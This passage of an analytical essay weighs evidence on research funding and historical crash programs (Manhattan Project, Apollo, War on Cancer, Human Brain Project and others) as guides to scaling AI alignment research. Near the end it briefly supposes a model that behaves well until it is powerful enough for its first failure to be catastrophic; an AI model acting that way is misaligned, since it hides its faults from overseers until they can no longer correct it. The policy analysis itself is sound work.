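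The quicker way is to persuade scientists in other subjects to switch. Kyle Myers estimated what this costs in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using calls in which the NIH offered money for work on topics it had chosen. Scientists mostly applied when the topic was close to what they already did, and it took a substantial amount of expected funding to get them to change topic even slightly. But the scientists who pursued these grants tended to be more productive, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

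For a machine learning researcher who already trains language models, much alignment work is a small change of topic of the kind Myers studied. The change is larger for a physicist or a mathematician, and his results suggest that larger changes take more money to induce. A funder can reduce the amount needed by offering problems that people can attack with methods they already know, but only if somebody has formulated the problems so that those methods apply.

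### Evidence that public research money pays

Some of the best evidence in favor of public research spending also comes from the NIH. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) used an accident of the NIH's rules to get around funders' habit of favoring promising fields. Reviewers score the applications, and each institute then funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Whether a research area has more applications just above the cutoff or just below it is largely luck. Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on each side and worked out which areas had received more than their expected share.

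An extra $10 million of this windfall funding led to about 2.7 additional patents by private companies, or one for every two to three grants. The standard error is about 1.4, so the real number could be a good deal smaller or larger. Half of the patents from NIH-funded research concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. The public money did not appear to drive out private research, since total patenting in the affected areas rose, including patents that cited no NIH-funded work.

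The elasticity of patents with respect to NIH funding is 0.44 in this estimate. It is below one because companies would have filed many of the patents without the NIH, so it isn't evidence of diminishing returns. The calculation assumes that every extra $10 million adds the same number of patents, however large the area's budget, so it can't show whether the tenth $10 million buys fewer patents than the first.

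Comparing lucky and unlucky areas would also miss most of what Goolsbee found. If a larger NIH budget raises the pay of all biologists, costs rise in both kinds of area, and the comparison shows no difference. Van Reenen makes this point about studies of individual firms and programs in general. So the two results are compatible. The NIH could be paying for useful research even if a sudden rise in its whole budget also made that research more expensive.

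A study of the whole economy is less exposed to the problem of rising salaries. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) classified every significant change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five large federal agencies and traced what happened to business productivity afterwards. It estimates that government research outside defense has earned returns of 140 to 210%. Money that only raised salaries would not have made businesses more productive, so the estimate should already be lower because of it.

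### Average returns and the return on the last dollar

If research returns several times its cost, a government should probably spend more on it, but the next dollar may still do much less than the previous ones did. In *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, Clancy estimates that all American research returns an average of about $5.50 in economic benefit per dollar, while an additional government dollar returns $2 to $5.

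Park, Lee and Kim studied the 2009 economic stimulus, which unexpectedly gave the NIH money to fund grant applications it would otherwise have turned down. The research this money funded did 7% to 43% worse than normally funded research, depending on the measure.

Clancy's figures put the marginal return at 36 to 93% of the average. When output grows as a fixed power of spending, that ratio equals the elasticity, so the figures provide a separate rough check on the formula. A tenfold budget would yield 2.3 times the benefits at 0.36 and 8.5 times at 0.93. The upper end is more encouraging than the values from the defense build-up, but it comes from fairly small additions to a very large system.

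High average returns are also most reassuring for small budget increases. Suppose the average return is $5.50 per dollar and the elasticity is one half. An additional dollar then returns $2.75, which is excellent. After a tenfold increase in spending, the average return falls to $1.74, and the last dollar returns 87 cents. Clancy favors more government research but doubts that the country could increase it tenfold and still earn a good return. He says there is no good evidence on changes that large.

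The economic break-even point matters less for alignment, because a government might pay for research that loses money if it made a catastrophe less likely. It would still want to know if the last $10 billion was buying much less than the first.

### Spillovers and the goal itself

Most of these studies count any economic benefit as a success, but a program with a single goal needs a narrower measure. Some of the patents that Azoulay and colleagues traced were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. An economist would include them in the return on the grant, but a funder who wanted to cure only the targeted disease would count only about half of all the patents. Similarly, a grant for research on overseeing highly capable AI systems might end up making chatbots more pleasant to use. If the share of work that benefits other goals is the same at every budget, the elasticity doesn't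 change, but the economic figures always overstate progress toward the program's goal.

The wartime contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development had large effects on the wider economy. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat 2023) found that they helped create clusters of high-technology industry across the United States, with more new companies and jobs, and that the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. Growth seems to have led to more growth as firms and researchers gathered in the same places. This is some evidence for the network effects that could make research more productive as it expands. But the agency was buying weapons and medicines for a war, and the clusters don't show how efficiently it got them.

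Apollo-era spending looks much worse by the same standard. NASA tended to choose places that were already good at space technology, and Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, wanted to separate the effect of the money from the effect of that choice. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space research to identify the technologies the space race required, then used patents to find the American counties and industries that had worked on them before Sputnik.

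Kantor and Whalley told the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) that those industries grew by 35 to 50% compared with others. But the growth didn't spread to other industries in the same county or to neighboring counties. The companies got larger without getting much more productive, and each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to output. The effects were hardly bigger around 1990 than in the 1960s. Kantor and Whalley called the economic effects "meaningful" in a July 2023 draft, but "only modest" in the published version.

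Kantor's explanation is that Apollo sped up the development of existing ideas and produced little new knowledge. Whalley thinks people should judge such a program by how much they value completing the mission. Apollo landed people on the moon, so a program can achieve its goal even if its economic return is poor. An alignment program could likewise be worth its cost without any commercial spinoffs. Kantor's point might be more of a problem for it, because many of the ideas it needs may not exist yet.

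### From the NIH to a small, young field

In 1998 the NIH already had thousands of laboratories, a large supply of trained scientists, reviewers with decades of practice, and about three rejected applications for every one it funded. It could immediately spend more money on proposals it had already received. A field with few established groups has no comparable supply of laboratories, scientists or proposals. The best studies of the NIH compare applications on either side of a funding cutoff, so they measure the effect of funding slightly more of an existing supply of proposals.

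A program that grew tenfold in five years would also expand much faster than the NIH did during its doubling, at 58% a year compared with about 12% after inflation. No study here covers growth close to that rate. If adjustment costs are convex, they would be far larger relative to the size of the field.

Alignment has one advantage over biomedical research, which is that it makes up only a small part of the market for people who understand machine learning. The NIH dominates biomedical research, so when it spends more, it raises pay across the whole market. On Byrd's rough count, alignment would have to recruit 4,500 people to grow tenfold, or 4.5 to 9% of all other AI researchers. That might be possible without raising pay across the whole market, in which case the supply elasticity would be well above the values implied by Goolsbee's results for physicists. The advantage would shrink as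 the program grew, and would disappear long before the field reached Byrd's target of one safety researcher for every two other AI researchers.

Recruits from machine learning would arrive with technical skills but would still need guidance on which alignment problems are worth working on. If nobody left, a field growing by 12% a year would have about 20% of its staff in their first two years. At 58% a year, the share would be 60%, so most potential supervisors would be newcomers themselves.

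## Crash programs that reached their goal

The Manhattan Project grew much faster than the NIH did during its doubling, and it tested an atomic bomb less than three years after President Roosevelt gave final approval. Apollo, the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, also achieved roughly what governments had asked of them. In each case, scientists already had a good idea of how to reach the goal when funding surged. Most of the money went to factories, hardware and production, except in the genome project, which spent years making its methods cheaper.

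### The Manhattan Project

The United States wanted an atomic bomb before Germany had one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in 1938 that a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron hits it, and physicists soon found that each split releases more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. In July 1941 a British committee codenamed MAUD estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry and that could be ready in about two years. *The Manhattan Project*, a Department of Energy history (Gosling, 2010), treats this report as the turning point. Only days earlier, American reviewers had told the government that they could not promise any immediate use for the research.

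Making the fuel was the hard part. Uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate the atoms by a tiny difference in weight. The alternative was to make plutonium from ordinary uranium in a reactor. On 1 December 1942 General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge, told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building a plutonium plant. The plant would depend on a sustained chain reaction, which nobody had produced until Enrico Fermi's team did so in Chicago the next day.

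The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service. An early estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Figures from the official history, which a reader posted under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), put spending for those years at $1.3 billion, about nine times the estimate. The Congressional Research Service says spending peaked in 1946, at 0.4% of GDP, but the posted figures show $939 million in 1944 and only $281 million in 1946.

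Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945:

| | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium plants | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, plutonium plants | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water | 64 | 3% |

Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) argues from these figures that building the bomb was more industrial production than scientific research. Los Alamos and the other research together cost about $2.3 billion in 2012 dollars, or less than $600 million a year. Some research was in the plants' budgets, so the true figure is higher. Even so, the part of the Manhattan Project most like alignment research probably cost no more each year than a few times what Coefficient Giving alone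 expects to commit to AI safety and related work in 2026.

The Manhattan Project's payroll reached 125,310 people in 22 months, but most of them built or ran plants. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand at most. Wellerstein reports that a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford left every month. At that rate, keeping 1,000 of them at work for a year meant hiring about 2,400 replacements.

The scientists came from existing laboratories. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, spent the first three months of 1943 traveling the country to recruit them, often from other war research. Several leading physicists were refugees from Europe, and Britain sent other scientists. Some recruits objected to working under military command, so Groves had to promise that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943.

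Groves decided quickly and accepted the waste that resulted. He gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose a reactor design, telling them that even wrong decisions were better than none. He also skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally build first. The first section of the electromagnetic uranium plant broke down almost at once, and four sections weren't running at the same time until April 1944, four months late.

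### Two fuels and several ways to make them

In May 1942 the government's scientific advisers could not tell which of four methods of making fuel would work best, so they recommended preparing all four for full production. One was to make plutonium in a reactor. The other three were to enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas in a centrifuge, by pushing the gas through a porous barrier, or by bending a beam of charged atoms with a magnet.

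Experts predicted poorly which uranium enrichment method would succeed. Many scientists at first thought the centrifuge was the most promising, but the project dropped it in November 1942 because its parts kept failing. The MAUD report had recommended the porous barrier and dismissed the other methods, and Berkeley Lab notes that most physicists in 1941 doubted the magnetic method. By early 1944, the barrier plant still had no usable barrier, while the magnets were producing enriched uranium, though too little.

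Groves then combined the methods. The barrier plant would enrich uranium partway, and the magnets would complete the enrichment. He also added a small plant that used heat to separate the uranium, a method that government scientists had rejected in 1940 but the Navy had continued to develop. The usual probability argument for parallel approaches counts each route as a success or a failure, so it leaves out the benefit of combining them. Here, several routes that were failing to meet their own schedules succeeded in combination.

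Having two fuels also gave the bomb's designers a fallback. In July 1944 they found that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early in the simple gun-like bomb they had planned. They had to switch to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium with explosives and had long been a low priority at Los Alamos. If implosion had failed, they could still have used uranium in a gun-like bomb. Both designs worked. The first test came in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Gosling judges that German scientists had made little progress toward a bomb.

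### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked for a landing on the moon and a safe return before the end of the decade. By then the United States had put one astronaut in space, for fifteen minutes. But the physics of the journey had been understood for centuries, and the armed forces had been building large rockets for years. NASA still needed a much bigger rocket, a craft that could land on the moon and take off again, and practice in joining two spacecraft in orbit.

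The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of Apollo at $19.4 billion at the time, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Planetary Society's *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* gives $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Rockets and spacecraft took $17.5 billion, or 68% of that total. Much of this counted as research and development in the accounting sense, because the engineers were designing things nobody had built before. But they worked to specifications, and a test could show whether an engine or a heat shield met them.

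NASA's own staff grew from about 10,000 in 1960 to about 36,000 in 1966. Its contractors' workforce grew tenfold in five years, to about 377,000, so growth of 58% a year is possible. However, the contractors could hire from a large aircraft and missile industry, and a team of experienced rocket engineers had moved to NASA from the Army.

NASA ran the Apollo program centrally and paid companies to do most of the work. It considered three ways of reaching the moon: flying there directly in one huge rocket, assembling a ship in Earth orbit, or sending a small lander down from a mother ship in lunar orbit. In 1962 it chose the third and developed only that one. Engineers could calculate the weight and fuel each plan needed, so NASA could reject two without building them, whereas Groves could not calculate which uranium plant would work.

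A fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in 1967 and delayed crewed flights by more than a year and a half. Apollo 11 still landed on the Moon in July 1969, within Kennedy's deadline, and five more landings followed.

### The Human Genome Project

The NIH and the Department of Energy began the Human Genome Project in 1990. They planned to read the order of the three billion chemical letters, or bases, in human DNA within 15 years, for about $3 billion. Biologists had known how to read DNA since the 1970s, and machines already did part of the work. The obstacle was the price of about $10 a base, at which the whole genome would have cost $30 billion, ten times the budget.

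So the project put off sequencing most of the human genome. It spent its early years mapping the chromosomes, sequencing smaller genomes such as yeast's, and improving the methods. In 1998, more than halfway through the schedule, it had sequenced only a small part of the human genome. By around 2000 the cost had fallen to something like 10 cents a base, or $300 million for the whole genome. If the managers had spent $200 million a year on sequencing from the beginning, the first year's money would have covered less than 1% of the genome.

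The Human Genome Project did not need a sudden burst of hiring. Its staff came mainly from existing genetics laboratories, joined by engineers and programmers, and machines took over more of the routine work as output grew. About 20 centers in six countries took part, and five of them did most of the sequencing. Each center took particular chromosomes or stretches of DNA and could finish its share without waiting for the others. The centers agreed to allow no more than one error in 10,000 bases and to put new data online within a day.

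In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to read the human genome in three years at a fraction of the public project's cost. It planned to break up the whole genome at once and have computers put the pieces back in order. The public project responded by concentrating its money on the largest centers, aiming for a rough draft first, and moving its final deadline from 2005 to 2003. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000.

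The competition clearly changed the public plan, but it's hard to say how much time it saved, because faster machines became available to both sides at about the same time and Celera used the public data in its own draft. The public project finished in 2003 for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. It left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that its methods could not read, and other scientists didn't fill those in until 2022.

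### Operation Warp Speed

The American government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, gives the goal as 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Researchers had known the virus's genetic sequence since January 2020, and the first trials in people had begun that March. They had also chosen a target, the spike protein that the virus uses to enter human cells.

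A new vaccine typically takes ten years or longer, according to the GAO. Warp Speed saved time by overlapping steps that companies normally take one after another. Most importantly, the government paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. The health department's fact sheet *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* says this raised the financial risk but not the risk from the product. If a trial failed, the government would have paid for useless doses, but nobody outside the trials would have received them.

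By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) puts the total at at least $29.8 billion by September 2021. Neither figure separates research from production, but the contracts included 1.7 billion doses for use in the United States, so manufacturing and purchases probably took most of the money. Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first to reach the American public, took no federal money for development but sold doses to the government.

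The program relied on companies that already had laboratories and trained staff, but it still ran short of people who could operate vaccine factories. The State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians and engineers, and program officials asked for 16 military staff to do quality control at two factories until the owners could hire their own. Materials that used to arrive within a week took 4 to 12 weeks.

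Warp Speed backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies. Two used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making the spike protein; two used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions; and two contained the protein itself. Only the protein technology had a record in licensed vaccines. Yet by January 2022 regulators had authorized both RNA vaccines and one of the virus-based ones but neither protein vaccine, so a government that had backed only the protein technology would still have been waiting for a vaccine.

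But all six vaccines targeted the spike protein, so all would have failed if that had been the wrong target. The officials had also chosen vaccines that already had promising data and could enter large trials by November 2020.

Regulators authorized the first two vaccines in December 2020, and trials showed that each was about 95% effective. Production took longer. By the end of January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a fifth of the goal, though by September the government had acquired enough to vaccinate 373 million people.

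### The selection problem

People remember these four programs because they worked, so it is hard to tell which of their features mattered. Suppose governments had run 100 crash programs, and all 20 that succeeded had clear goals, but so did 60 of the 80 that failed. A program with a clear goal would have had only a one in four chance of success, but someone who looked only at the successes might think a clear goal was decisive.

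At least one of these successes, the Manhattan Project, was a close call. DuPont told Groves in late 1942 that mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely, and implosion still looked unlikely to work in the summer of 1944. The Soviet Union had a rival, a clear goal and excellent rocket engineers, but it never landed anyone on the moon.

So the conditions these programs shared don't guarantee success, but they may be necessary. The Congressional Research Service considers three conditions besides money: the threat, the clarity of the goal, and the customer for the result. It uses them to argue that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are weak models for energy research, which since 1973 has had private customers and several conflicting goals.

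Alignment partly meets the condition about threat. Some governments take the danger seriously enough to fund the work, but no event like Pearl Harbor or Sputnik has made it a national priority. That affects how contractors and legislators treat a program, as well as its budget. In wartime, DuPont agreed to work on the Manhattan Project for its costs plus one dollar, and Congress gave the project what Groves called a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about it. If an alignment program overran its estimate ninefold in peacetime, its managers would probably have to justify the overrun.

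A bigger problem is that alignment has no test of success comparable to those of the earlier programs. Everyone could see whether the bomb exploded or the astronauts came home, and researchers could count infections in the vaccine trials. An alignment program could set itself narrower goals, such as removing a known fault from current models, but it might reach all of them without making future systems safe.

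Alignment also lacks a government customer. Governments bought the bombs, the moon rockets and the vaccines, but private companies would be the ones using most alignment methods. If a method made a model slower or less capable, the government might have to require companies by law to use it.

Alignment's supply of people is more promising, since it can recruit from machine learning much as Apollo's contractors recruited from the aircraft industry. But it would mainly hire researchers, who are hard to replace. Most of the Manhattan Project's recruits did jobs that someone else could take over the next month, but Los Alamos could hardly have worked if a fifth of its physicists had left every month.

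The state of the science may be the most important difference. The American government's first spending on uranium research was $6,000 in February 1940, and Fermi had recently thought that there was "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". The large sums came only after the MAUD report had estimated how much fuel a bomb would need and described how to make that fuel. No comparable document exists for alignment. If alignment research is closer to where bomb research was in 1940 than in 1942, a government might get more from paying several small groups to try to write one than from starting to build the equivalent of Oak Ridge.

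## Large programs that fell short of their goal

Between 1975 and 1980 the United States spent an average of $7 billion a year, in 2008 dollars, on energy technology research. This matched Apollo's yearly average, but the program did not free the country from imported oil. The War on Cancer, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and Europe's Human Brain Project also fell short of what their founders had promised. The last two spent roughly $40 million and €60 million a year, too little to count as megaprojects, but they are useful comparisons because both tried to build or understand something that thinks.

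### Energy research after 1973

The Arab oil embargo of 1973 led the American government to look for new sources of energy. By 2008 it had spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars, a fifth more than Apollo cost. The Congressional Research Service identifies three aims: a wider range of energy sources, technologies that could make a profit, and a cleaner environment. These aims often conflicted. Making liquid fuel from coal, for example, would reduce oil imports, but it was dirty and cost more than oil.

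The priorities also kept changing. According to the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), officials favored substitutes for oil until the early 1980s, then long-term research, and after 1992 they favored renewable energy and efficiency. From 1978 to 1981, over 73% of the very large fossil fuel budget went to turning coal and oil shale into liquid fuel and gas. Managers went straight from laboratory equipment to very large plants, much as Groves had done with uranium.

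In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to get synthetic fuel plants built. Congress planned to provide $88 billion, with almost $20 billion available immediately, and set production targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. In "The Death of Synfuels" (*Resources*, early 1986), Hans Landsberg calls the first target "wholly unrealistic". Meeting it would have required about ten plants costing some $4 billion each, and nobody had built even one of that size. Landsberg thinks the production targets distorted the whole effort, and that the corporation should have tried to learn how the technology performed.

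When Congress set those targets, oil cost about $40 a barrel and engineers expected synthetic fuel to cost about $60. That seemed tolerable while people expected oil to reach $80 or more. Instead, the price of oil began to fall in 1982 and eventually dropped below $20. Companies abandoned their projects, and in December 1985 President Reagan signed a law closing the corporation. One plant in North Dakota, with a $1.5 billion federal loan guarantee, did turn coal into gas, but its owners abandoned it because they couldn't run it at a profit without more government help.

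Unlike NASA, which could use a rocket whatever it cost, energy companies had to sell their synthetic fuel in competition with ordinary oil. The government could have covered the difference in price, but a subsidy of $40 a barrel on 500,000 barrels a day would have cost about $7.3 billion a year for as long as oil stayed cheap. More money would have produced more fuel, but companies would have stopped making it when the subsidy ended. The plan may still have been reasonable at the start. Landsberg describes it as national energy insurance, and insurance can be worth buying even if it is never needed.

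The best defense of the energy program is that other parts of it paid off. The National Academies' *Overall Findings and Recommendations*, a chapter of the same 2001 study, gives these estimates in billions of 1999 dollars:

| | Cost | Economic benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | 7 | 30 |
| Fossil fuels, 1978–1986 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Fossil fuels, 1986–2000 | 4.5 | 7.4 |

The fossil fuel programs returned 57 cents per dollar in the crisis years and $1.64 per dollar later, on a smaller budget. The later managers also chose a wider range of projects, so the smaller budget may not explain the improvement. Most of the $30 billion from efficiency came from three modest projects on refrigerators, windows and lighting. The $30 billion covers only the projects the committee studied, which cost about a fifth of the $7 billion, but it may include some of industry's contribution, which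 the committee couldn't always separate from the government's.

Refrigerators and windows also needed private buyers. The committee stresses how much government standards did to drive innovation in buildings, and notes that the standards were often based on the department's own research. So a government can create demand for what it has paid to invent even when it isn't the customer. But this requires a law, which a larger research budget can't replace.

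### The War on Cancer

In December 1969 campaigners told President Nixon in a newspaper advertisement that he could cure cancer. They quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who believed the country lacked only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon. They suggested conquering the disease by 1976, the country's 200th birthday.

Nixon signed the National Cancer Act two years later. The law authorized about $1.6 billion over three years and let the director of the National Cancer Institute, which is part of the NIH, send a budget request directly to the president. The institute's annual budget grew from about $230 million in 1971 to about $1 billion in 1980, roughly doubling after inflation. The institute spent the money on university grants, research contracts and a network of cancer centers.

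The optimism had some basis, since by 1971 doctors were curing many children with acute leukemia and many patients with Hodgkin's disease by combining several drugs. But most common adult cancers did not respond the same way. In 1986 John Bailar and Elaine Smith reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the cancer death rate was still rising after adjustment for the aging population. They called 35 years of work aimed mainly at treatment a "qualified failure".

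The cancer death rate peaked in 1991 and then fell by about a third by 2022. Katrina Goddard and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Oncology* in 2024 that prevention, screening and treatment together averted 5.94 million American deaths from cancers of the lung, breast, bowel, prostate and cervix from 1975 to 2020. The decline in smoking accounted for 3.45 million of these, or 58%. Screening accounted for about 22% and better treatment for about 20%.

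Research contributed to the fall in smoking, to screening and to treatment, but some of it predated the War on Cancer. Scientists had shown by 1950 that smokers were far more likely to get lung cancer, and the test for early signs of cervical cancer dates from the 1940s. If the program gets credit for all the deaths averted by treatment, none of those averted by the fall in smoking, and anywhere from none to all of those averted by screening, it accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the total. This estimate leaves out childhood leukemia, where treatment explains nearly all of the rise in five-year survival, from about one child in ten in the 1960s to about nine in ten now.

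The promises were missed mainly because biologists did not yet know what cancer was. The institute had a large program to find viruses that cause human cancer, but viruses turned out to cause only a minority of cases. But in 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues, studying a virus that causes tumors in chickens, showed that the virus's cancer gene came from a gene in normal cells. This finding helped lead to the modern view that most cancers grow from damage to a person's own genes. In 2001 American regulators approved imatinib, a drug that blocks the product of one such damaged gene.

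More money in 1971 would have paid mostly for more trials of drugs that doctors had chosen without knowing what drove cancer. It might also have sped up the genetic discoveries, since public grants supported much of that work. The best defense of the program is that it paid to train biologists and develop tools for a science that didn't exist when Congress passed the law. But even a very generous budget could hardly have produced 30 years of biological discoveries in the five years the campaigners had in mind.

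### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build large parallel computers, in which many processors work at once, and use them for AI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives its budget as ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and its staff as around 100 young engineers. A central institute called ICOT led the work and included people from Japan's big computer companies. The ministry hoped to overtake the American industry and to answer the complaint that Japan only copied it, according to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009).

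The project's main technical choice, made at the beginning, was to base everything on logic programming. In logic programming, a person supplies facts and rules and the computer looks for a proof, whereas in an ordinary program the person writes out the steps for the computer to follow. For example, given the facts that Ann is Bob's mother and Bob is Carl's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Ann is Carl's grandmother. A harder question has many possible lines of proof, and the designers hoped to make the search fast by dividing it among many processors. Ueda (2018), in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, calls logic programming the project's "central working hypothesis".

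ICOT built its machines, and they ran at about the planned speed, but ordinary computers had improved enormously by then. Suppose a specialized machine starts out ten times as fast as an ordinary one at the same price. If ordinary machines double in speed every two years, they catch up in less than seven years unless the specialized design improves too. Companies that sold millions of ordinary chips could spend far more on improving them than ICOT could on machines with hardly any buyers. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), by the American computer scientist Carl Hewitt, reports that Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products.

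Faster hardware would not have made the AI part of the plan work. People would still have had to write the rules, and they can't write down most of what they know about recognizing a face or understanding a sentence. The AI systems that later succeeded at these tasks learned from large numbers of examples.

Those systems also run on thousands of processors at once, so the project was right about parallel computing. Even Hewitt, a long-standing critic of logic programming, credits it for that. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022), a history of the best-known logic programming language, adds that the project produced many results on parallel databases and automated theorem proving. The project also trained a generation of Japanese researchers in subjects that the country had neglected.

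With ten times the budget, ICOT could have built faster machines and perhaps stayed ahead of commercial chips for longer. But all its teams would still have depended on the same hypothesis about how to get intelligent behavior from a computer. A small grant to people working on learning from examples would have been a better use of the money, and the original budget could easily have covered it.

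### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED audience that within ten years a supercomputer would be able to simulate a human brain. In 2013 the European Commission chose the Human Brain Project, which he led, as one of two research "flagships" that would each receive about €1 billion over a decade. The Commission wanted European industry to catch up in computing. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, published in October 2015, reports that few of the selection jury's 25 members were neuroscientists.

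The dispute escalated within a year, when the leaders' plan for the next phase dropped 18 laboratories and a subproject on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behavior. On 7 July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists published an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), and over 800 eventually signed it. They said the project was too narrow and badly governed, and asked for a transparent review. If that failed, they wanted the Commission to spend the money on grants to individual investigators, and they pledged not to apply for the project's partner grants.

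A mediation committee of 27 scientists reported in March 2015 and, with two dissenters, agreed with the critics on almost every point. It found that Markram and two colleagues controlled the board that distributed the money, some of which went to their own work. Markram also belonged to all the advisory boards he reported to. The committee told the project to set a few concrete goals it could reach in the time available, restore cognitive neuroscience and open part of the budget to outsiders. A month earlier, the directors had voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger board. Zachary Mainen, who helped organize the letter, said in Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* that the change was in the right direction but might not go far enough.

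The project ended in September 2023 without a simulated brain. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) nevertheless judged it a success in their evaluation for the Commission, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*. They cite more than 500 researchers, over 3,000 publications, a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the brain, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and simulation tools. They also note that the project beat nine of its 15 performance targets, but the project had set those targets itself, and several measured how many institutions used EBRAINS. They concede that the brain is "still not fully understood".

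*Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a 2023 *Nature* article republished by *Scientific American*, includes a more independent defense. John Ngai, who runs the American government's rival brain program, thinks EBRAINS is valuable and that gathering data is a reasonable way to spend money when the route to a larger goal is uncertain. Doctors in 11 French hospitals were also testing whether models of individual patients' brains could improve epilepsy surgery. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, was less impressed and said he saw "bits of the brain" rather than the brain itself.

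Lack of money was a problem. The project received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, and Research Professional News reported that the mediators had warned about falling EU funds, widening goals and reluctant national agencies. But the quarrel began in the first year, when the full sum still seemed likely to arrive. More money might have kept the 18 laboratories in the plan, but Markram's team still wouldn't have known which details of a neuron matter for thinking, or how to recognize a correct simulation. Critics compared the plan to copying a computer atom by atom in the hope of understanding its software.

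The other flagship of 2013 had the same funder and the same promised budget as the Human Brain Project. Its task was to find industrial uses for graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick that physicists had already isolated and studied. It avoided controversy, and companies joined quickly. The state of the science may not fully explain this, because the graphene project was also more loosely run than the Human Brain Project. Despite the Human Brain Project's troubles, Stix (2021) lists it with CERN, the European physics laboratory, as a possible model for large European collaborations on AI.

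### Which case is most like alignment

Like energy research, alignment research depends on private companies to adopt its results. The history of refrigerators suggests that regulation can get companies to adopt a method once it works. It is harder to judge whether researchers know enough to develop such a method, and people in the field disagree about it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the basic science is missing. His 2018 dialogue *The Rocket Alignment Problem* is about people who want to reach the moon before anybody has worked out calculus or orbits. They can build bigger rockets, but they can't calculate where to point them. In alignment, nobody can yet state precisely what it means for a model to have the goals its developers intended, or predict from its training how it will behave in a very different situation. On this view,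 a large engineering program would be premature.

Other researchers see alignment as largely an engineering problem. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, has argued that researchers can make progress by training a model, finding out where it misbehaves, and changing the training. He also points out that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so people might be able to supervise systems that outperform them. Training on human feedback has worked well without much theory. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that lacked this training.

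Chris Olah of Anthropic has described the possible difficulty of AI safety on a scale that includes the steam engine, Apollo and P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science. The steam engine supports Leike's side, because engineers built and improved steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of them in 1824. Some boilers exploded, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Alignment researchers can learn the same way if failures show up early and do limited damage, but not if a model behaves well until it is powerful enough for its first serious failure to be a catastrophe.

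So the engineering view is convincing for faults that people can see in current models, but much less convincing for systems more capable than their overseers, where public money is most needed.

The War on Cancer is probably the closest of the four cases to alignment research. In 1971 doctors had treatments that worked on a few cancers, didn't fully understand why, and expected them to work on the rest. Alignment researchers have methods that work fairly well on present models and are unsure how far they will extend. Alignment may also turn out to be several problems with one name, as cancer did. However, cancer researchers could at least count deaths, while alignment, like the Human Brain Project, has no agreed measure of success.

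The comparison with cancer is encouraging because it suggests that public money can eventually create a missing science, but getting from the chicken virus to imatinib took 25 years. Alignment experiments are much faster than clinical trials, so the delay could be far shorter, but an alignment program might have only a few years.

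## Evidence on one central laboratory or many separate groups

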